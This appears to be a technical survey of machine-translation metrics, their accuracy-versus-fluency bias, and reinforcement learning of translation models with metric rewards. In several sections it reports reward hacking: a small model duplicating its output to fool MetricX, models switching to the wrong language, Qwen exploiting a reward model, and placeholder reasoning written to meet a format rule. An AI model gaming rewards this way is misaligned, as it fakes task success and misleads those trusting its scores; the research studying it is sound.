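*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, from the University of Alberta and Google, examined MQM scores from five WMT tests in 2023 and 2024. In 133 of the 463 system pairs (29%), one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. The table shows how often each score matched the accuracy ranking, and how often it was right when accuracy and fluency agreed. The figures are averages over the five tests.

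| Score | Matches accuracy when the two disagree | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| total MQM score | 86% | 100% |
| CometKiwi-22-XXL | 78% | 92% |
| BLEU | 71% | 74% |
| chrF | 71% | 76% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 90% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 log probability | 38% | 81% |

All the translation metrics lean towards accuracy, COMET-22 slightly more than MetricX-24, but none leans as far as the human total. This may be because metrics make random errors, which pull the percentage towards 50. Even a metric that the researchers trained only on accuracy errors matched accuracy in just 65% of cases, about the same as MetricX-24.

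The results also vary widely between tests. MetricX-24 matched accuracy for 94% of the disputed English–German pairs in 2023 but 42% in 2024. Each test had 17 to 38 disputed pairs, so a few pairs can change the percentage considerably.

A second experiment compared pairs of translations of the same segment instead of system rankings. The researchers measured how much each metric's score changed per MQM point, first in pairs with equal fluency scores but different accuracy scores, then in pairs with equal accuracy scores but different fluency scores. One point of accuracy error changed MetricX-24's score about 1.5 times as much as one point of fluency error, and COMET-22's about 1.7 times as much. The MQM total weights both kinds of point equally, so by this measure the neural metrics undervalue fluency compared with human annotators, but only moderately.

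### How the test of metrics favours accuracy

WMT tests metrics by how well they reproduce the ranking of systems by total MQM score. That ranking depends mostly on whichever varies more between systems, accuracy or fluency. Suppose three systems have 1, 2 and 3 points of accuracy errors, and 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 points of fluency errors. Their totals are 2.3, 3.2 and 4.1. A metric that measures only accuracy will order all three pairs correctly, and one that measures only fluency will get all three wrong.

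In the five tests, the variance between systems was on average three times as large for accuracy as for fluency. Ranking systems by accuracy alone gave the same order as the total score for 96% of pairs, compared with 76% for fluency alone.

The variance may be larger for accuracy because MQM penalises accuracy errors more heavily, or because the systems in the test happen to differ more in accuracy. To separate these explanations, the researchers divided the variation between systems by the variation among each system's own translations. Heavier penalties would raise both, so their effect would cancel out in the ratio. The ratio was still higher for accuracy (38.5) than for fluency (7.7), so the choice of systems contributes to the imbalance.

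They then built artificial systems from the real translations. With 12 real systems, for example, the first artificial system contains the most accurate of the 12 translations of each segment, the second contains the second most accurate, and so on down to the least accurate. Twelve more were built in the same way, ranked by fluency. In the main experiment, these 24 replaced the real systems, which brought the ratios much closer together, at 94 for accuracy and 72 for fluency.

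This changed how the metrics ranked when they were judged by the share of system pairs they ordered correctly. CometKiwi-22-XXL fell from first place to seventh, while a version of MetricX that the researchers trained themselves rose from seventh to third. Keeping the real systems and adding the artificial ones also made the test less biased towards accuracy.

However, the change barely helped fluency metrics. One trained only on fluency errors rose from thirteenth place to twelfth, while its accuracy-only counterpart rose from fourth to first. An accuracy-only metric should not have won if the artificial systems had removed all of the bias. The total MQM score still agreed with accuracy in 74% of the disputed pairs, so the human standard was still biased towards accuracy.

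The artificial systems are also unlike any real one, since no developer builds a system that always produces the worst available translation. Behzad Shayegh, the lead researcher, later abandoned them for this reason. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, keep the real systems but give some of them more weight in the test. They describe the balance by

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

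where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the weighted variances of the systems' accuracy and fluency scores. At 0.5 the two vary equally. With equal weights, the variances from the earlier study give values between 0.69 and 0.88. A researcher chooses the desired value, and software finds the weights that reach it while staying as close to equal as possible.

Weights cannot produce every balance between accuracy and fluency. Two systems that differ by two points in accuracy and one in fluency have a β of $4/(4+1)=0.8$ between them. If every pair in the test has a β of at least 0.8, no set of weights can lower the β of the whole test to 0.5.

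Shayegh and Kazemi no longer describe their aim as removing bias. Nobody knows how all existing translation systems are distributed, so there is no neutral sample to correct towards. A researcher testing metrics for legal translation might reasonably want accuracy to dominate, while one working on novels might not.

### A test to separate the explanations

Separate human scores make it possible to tell a faulty metric from a real conflict. Annotators need to rate the same system's translations before and after optimisation. If the metric has risen, the ratings can have changed in four ways:

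| Accuracy | Fluency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| better | better | the system was still below the frontier |
| better | worse | accuracy and fluency conflict |
| worse | better | the metric overrates fluent mistranslations |
| worse | worse | the metric is wrong about both |

A single human score can hide these differences. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reported similar overall MQM scores for English–German with and without metrics to choose the translations. But the best metric-based methods produced fewer register errors, such as using a familiar form of address where a formal one was needed, and more wrongly chosen words. For English–Russian, the same methods roughly halved the number of wrongly chosen words.

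The Chinese–English manuals in the study by Kovacs and colleagues illustrate each explanation. Choosing translations by MetricX produced more errors in both accuracy and fluency than greedy decoding, so its scores were wrong. BLEURT's hotel review is a more extreme case of the same failure.

With the ensemble of metrics, accuracy errors fell while fluency errors rose. A real conflict between the two would produce this pattern, and differences between systems cannot explain it, because all the translations came from one language model. But the sample of manuals was small, so the result could be due to chance.

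Even a large and reliable result of this kind would not prove that the loss of fluency was unavoidable, because another of the 128 candidates might have been just as accurate and easier to read. For the seller's reply about shipping an order, for example, the greedy translation was as accurate as the ensemble's choice and had fewer fluency errors. To show that accuracy and fluency conflict, annotators would have to rate many candidates for each sentence and find that none of the most accurate ones read as well as a less accurate one.

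## 2025–2026: language models rewarded by metrics

From 2025, several teams trained language models to translate using metric scores as rewards. In one experiment, training on a single metric raised the share of translations in the wrong language from 8% to 92%. Extra checks in the reward prevented this, and native speakers preferred the resulting translations to the starting model's. Some teams also rewarded naturalness directly, but there is little evidence of how much this changed the output.

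### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these teams used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of translations of the same source text, usually 8 or 16, and the reward function scores each one. Training then makes the translations that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. How strongly it does so depends on the advantage, which for translation *i* with reward $r_i$ is

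$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose a model writes four translations of "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", and a metric gives them these made-up scores:

| Translation | Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| my teacher is nice | 90 | +20 | +1.26 |
| my female teacher is nice | 80 | +10 | +0.63 |
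| my teacher is new | 60 | −10 | −0.63 |
| teacher nice | 50 | −20 | −1.26 |

The average is 70 and the standard deviation is 15.8. The group's average replaces the critic, a separate model that older methods train to predict the reward. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if every candidate in a group succeeds, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal.

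Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 71, 70.5, 69.5 and 69 would give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table. This matters for over-optimisation because four good translations that differ only by the metric's random error can change the model as much as four that really differ in quality.

Developers can keep the changes small in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a translation's probability by more than a set amount, typically 20%, before the model generates new samples. This limits each step but not the total change over many steps. Developers can also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, but two of the teams discussed below set this penalty to zero.

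### High scores for faulty translations

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation for languages with few parallel texts. Without reference translations, they had to use quality estimation (QE), and chose MetricX in its reference-free mode. They reversed its usual sign, so its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. They give these scores for faulty translations of three sentences:

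| Fault | Gymnastics, English–Chinese | Doorbell, English–Chinese | Workers, French–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| added content | −2.05 | −3.70 | −0.29 |
| wrong language | −2.36 (Korean) | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.35 (Italian) |
| source reworded, not translated | −3.08 | −0.66 | −0.37 |

The doorbell sentence says that Jamie Siminoff started his company, Ring, when he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. The Chinese version with added content says that the company's main business was originally to attract customers with doorbells. An untranslated English paraphrase scored three points higher. The examples don't include MetricX scores for correct translations, so they don't show that each faulty output would outscore a good translation. But all the scores are near the top of a 25-point scale.

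One very small model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also use a reference translation, which is supplied in the same block of text as the translation being scored. Liu and colleagues think that MetricX treated the second copy as the reference and so found a perfect match. After training, this model repeated its translation in every output, but larger models did not develop the fault. Trial and error is enough to explain the repetition, so it is not evidence that the model intended to deceive.

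Larger models failed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on MetricX alone, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. The same kind of error had become more common in earlier experiments with QE rewards.

### WALAR: checking the language and the words

To prevent these faults, Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. They call the method WALAR. For a source *x* and a translation *y*, the reward is

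$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*F* is a word-alignment score between 0 and 1. A multilingual language model represents each word in its context as numbers, and software uses these numbers to pair source words with translated words of similar meaning. Precision *P* is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall *R* is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. The score is $F=2PR/(P+R)$.

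For "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the translation "my teacher is nice" could have four pairs among four words, which earns the full 20 points. "My teacher is nice and everyone likes her" has the same four pairs among eight words. Its precision is 4/8, its recall is 4/4, and *F* is 0.67, so it earns 13.3 points. Copied source words would pair perfectly with themselves, so the software first masks any parts of the translation in another language.

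Word alignment may also make translations more literal. "Tomorrow's a different beast" has five words if "'s" counts separately, and the literal German "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest" could match all of them. The more idiomatic "Morgen ist alles anders" might match only three, leaving "alles", "a" and "beast" unmatched. *F* would be 0.67, and the idiomatic version would need a MetricX score 6.7 points higher to make up the difference. Liu and colleagues did not test whether translations became more literal.

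The researchers trained three models on 254,000 news sentences without any translations. They then tested the models on 1,414 language directions, translating between seven languages and about a hundred others, both ways. The table gives average scores before and after training. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into pieces in the same way for every language. The researchers used both neural metrics with reference translations, and gave the worst possible score on these metrics to any translation in the wrong language.

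| Starting model | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3, 8 billion parameters | 17.3 → 19.5 | 65.0 → 71.3 | −7.4 → −5.4 |
| TranslateGemma, 4 billion | 16.0 → 17.0 | 63.2 → 66.1 | −8.3 → −6.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.8 → 14.3 | 54.1 → 57.9 | −11.8 → −10.4 |

WALAR improved LLaMAX3 on all three metrics, and the model's average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that judged the translations, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. But NLLB, an older, specialised translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, still had a higher spBLEU score (24.3) and a better MetricX score (−4.8).

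Native speakers also compared LLaMAX3's translations from before and after the training. They saw the two in random order and could choose either one or call them equal. For Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in 24%. For English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. This is good evidence that WALAR improved translation overall in these two directions. Because the annotators gave only one overall preference, it does not show how much of the improvement came from accuracy and how much from fluency.

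### What each check contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMAX3 with parts of the reward missing. The spBLEU and XCOMET scores below are for translation out of the seven main languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
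| complete reward | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check fixed the worst fault. With it, XCOMET rose five points above the starting model's score, but spBLEU fell by more than three. Adding word alignment raised spBLEU again and brought the average output length close to the references' 62 tokens.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in spBLEU to added content. This can explain only part of the fall, because the starting model's translations were even longer and scored higher. The model may also have moved to freer wording, or replaced correct content with invented content of the same length. The human evaluation did not include the version without word alignment, so nobody knows whether readers would have liked its translations less.

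The weight on word alignment had to be neither too low nor too high:

| Weight | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because it gave the highest spBLEU score. They trusted spBLEU more for languages with little data, and suspected that training on MetricX had inflated the neural scores. Their choice is a reasonable precaution against metric errors, but it does not protect against a loss of naturalness, because spBLEU and word alignment can both favour literal translations. A weight of 5 produced four-fifths of the spBLEU gain and the highest XCOMET score.

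The team also tested whether repeated training was necessary. They had the starting model write 32 translations of each sentence, selected the one with the highest complete reward, and trained the model on these selections in the ordinary way. This raised spBLEU to 18.8 and XCOMET to 67.3, compared with 19.5 and 71.3 for GRPO. With the checks in place, reinforcement learning gained more than a single round of selection, at least by these metrics.

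### RIVAL: updating the reward model

WALAR's checks only cover faults the researchers already knew about. With RIVAL, Li and colleagues tried to keep up with new faults by retraining the reward model as the translations changed. Using Chinese subtitles from the video platform Bilibili, they trained the reward model to score GPT-4o's English translations higher than those of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters.

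The reward model chose correctly for 99.5% of pairs, yet Qwen still learned to exploit it. Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the uniformity of the data. A reward model can learn to distinguish two models' translation styles without learning to judge translations in neither style. Once training had changed how Qwen translated, the reward model was scoring text unlike any of its training examples.

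In each round of RIVAL, the team collects the translator's latest output and trains the reward model to score it below GPT-4o's translations. They include some output from earlier rounds so that the reward model does not forget old faults. They then train the translator against the updated reward model. GPT-4o scored the subtitles on several qualities from 1 to 4:

| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | CometKiwi |
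|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 2.52 | 3.32 | 64.03 |
| trained on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 3.32 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 3.84 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 3.57 | 66.49 |

The second round surpassed ordinary training on GPT-4o's translations. In the third, GPT-4o's scores fell while the CometKiwi score, which was not used in training, kept rising. Updating the reward model evidently delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Accuracy and coherence fell together, so a tradeoff between meaning and fluency does not explain the decline.

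GPT-4o is not an impartial judge, since it also wrote the translations the model was learning to match. Three human annotators gave average scores close to GPT-4o's, which supports using it as a judge, but the scores for each round come from GPT-4o alone.

To stabilise the training, Li and colleagues had the reward model predict BLEU as well. They tested this on WMT data because the subtitles had no human references. For English into Chinese, three rounds without BLEU in the reward lowered the BLEU score from 31.5 to 30.1 and raised CometKiwi from 65.4 to 71.9. With BLEU in the reward, the BLEU score reached 39.4 and CometKiwi 72.6. Both versions got worse at English into German, which was not in the training data, with CometKiwi falling from 71.5 to about 69 or 70. The subtitle experiment did not include BLEU in the reward, so it is unclear whether BLEU would have prevented the decline in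 the third round.

### How the reward changes the style

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared three rewards while keeping the starting model and training data the same. They trained Qwen2.5 on 13,130 examples in Chinese and English with BLEU, with CometKiwi, or with the sum of the two. The model also had to write out some reasoning before its translation, and it lost points if it did not follow the required format. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, translating from English into Chinese:

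| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU and CometKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

According to Feng and colleagues, the BLEU reward led to literal translations that sometimes lost nuance. The CometKiwi reward favoured meaning and led to wording further from the reference, while the mixed reward gave a style in between. They base this on examples, because nobody rated the translations. The BLEU reward also lowered CometKiwi from 68.3 to 65.4 and XCOMET from 85.0 to 82.1, which fits their account of lost nuance.

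Training on the mixed reward also produced a slightly higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, in both translation directions. BLEU gives a rough signal for single sentences, so CometKiwi may have helped the model find better translations that also happened to match the reference.

The scores of the model trained on CometKiwi need more caution. It had a higher XCOMET score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.2), although XCOMET was not part of the reward. But WMT's 2025 ranking showed that a small model can lead on several related neural metrics and still be well behind in human ratings. The model's BLEU score of 23.1 is another reason for doubt. Freer wording may not fully explain it, because Claude and GPT-4o also translate freely but scored 38.6 and 41.1. The rest of the gap could come from a peculiar style, or from errors that neither CometKiwi nor XCOMET detects.

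Feng and colleagues also found that Llama and Tower models often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text, which was enough to earn the points for following the format rule. This probably did little harm to the translations, because Qwen2.5 scored about as well when the researchers trained it to translate without written reasoning.

### Rewards for naturalness

Checking the language or updating a reward model can remove serious faults, but a correct, stiff sentence such as "My female teacher is nice" would pass either test. To make such sentences read better, a reward has to include a measure of how they read. Google's translation research team did this for the open models it describes in *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). They first trained Gemma 3, a general language model, on human translations and on translations by Gemini that they had selected with MetricX. They then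 applied reinforcement learning with five rewards:

| Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|
| MetricX, without a reference | overall quality |
| AutoMQM, a language model trained on MQM annotations | individual errors and their severity |
| chrF | overlap with a machine-made reference |
| naturalness rater | phrases that a native speaker would not use |
| general reward model | reasoning, following instructions and other abilities |

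For the naturalness rater, the team prompted the same language model they were going to train. The rater marks unnatural phrases in a translation, unless the source text is also unnatural there. These marks apply to particular words, whereas ordinary rewards give the whole translation a single score. In "My female teacher is nice", the penalty could fall on "female" alone, so that training targets the word that needs to change.

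This design has two likely weaknesses. The rater comes from the model being trained, so it may not detect habits the model already has. It also judges one translation at a time, so it measures fluency more than the naturalness of the output as a whole. If the model always wrote "nice" and never "kind", the rater would find no fault in any single sentence.

Professional translators then marked errors in the output of both models with 27 billion parameters, using texts from WMT's 2025 test. The same person rated both versions of each document. These are some of the MQM scores, where lower is better:

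| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

TranslateGemma did better in seven of the ten language pairs, about equally well in the two with German as the target, and worse from Japanese into English. The team traced the worse Japanese result to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. This kind of loss is to be expected when optimising neural metrics, which often overlook wrong names.

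For English into German, the MetricX error score fell by more than a quarter, from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators' score, which came from a different test set, did not improve. Gemma 3 was already strong in German, so there may have been few errors left for training to remove. MetricX had also influenced the choice of training examples and the reward.

These human scores compare the finished model with Gemma 3, so the gains could come from the new training examples, the other four rewards or the naturalness rater. To measure the rater's effect, the team would need to train a second model without it and have people score accuracy and fluency separately. Liu and colleagues later trained a small TranslateGemma model further with WALAR's reward, which has no naturalness term. The model's metric scores rose, but they did not measure whether its translations became less natural.

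Tencent also put fluency into the reward for its translation models. In *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a language model scores each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency of terms and style, and suitability for the target culture, and the training combines these scores into one number. Separate scores make it possible to see which quality has changed, but a large enough gain in fluency can still offset a loss of accuracy in the combined number. How often this happens depends on the weight given to each score and on how well the language model detects each kind of error.

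### Comparing translations in pairs

Language-model judges can also select translations without further training. In UvA-MT, the University of Amsterdam's entry to WMT26, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote eight translations of every text. Wu and colleagues showed the model its latest translation and asked for a better one, seven times in a row, instead of sampling the eight independently.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was then prompted to judge which translation in each pair was "more accurate and more natural in the target language", so a single verdict covered both qualities. Each pair appeared in both orders. A win scored 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

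Suppose the judge prefers "my teacher is nice" to "my teacher is kind" in both orders, and "my teacher is kind" to "my female teacher is nice" in both orders. When it compares "my teacher is nice" with "my female teacher is nice", it chooses whichever comes first. Those last two verdicts cancel out, and the totals are:

| Translation | Against "nice" | Against "kind" | Against "female" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
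| my teacher is nice | – | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| my teacher is kind | −2 | – | +2 | 0 |
| my female teacher is nice | 0 | −2 | – | −2 |

Comparing every pair of a text's 16 translations in both orders would take 240 judgements. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 142 by first finding the best translation from each model, then comparing each winner with the other model's translations.

Before entering, Wu and colleagues tested the judge on WMT's 2025 human scores, where it ranked translations better than the learned metrics did. Without reasoning first, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the annotators' favourite among eight Russian translations in 36.0% of cases, about twice as often as MetricX (17.5%). For Chinese, the two were close, at 20.2% and 18.2%. Asking the judge to reason first made little difference, so the team used direct answers for their entry.

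The annotators' scores are evidence that the judge ranks translations better than the learned metrics do. However, those scores combine meaning and style, so a judge could agree with them more closely without being better at recognising natural-sounding language. The eight translations in the test also came from different systems, whereas UvA-MT had to choose among successive revisions by the same model. Such revisions may differ less, which would make the choice harder.
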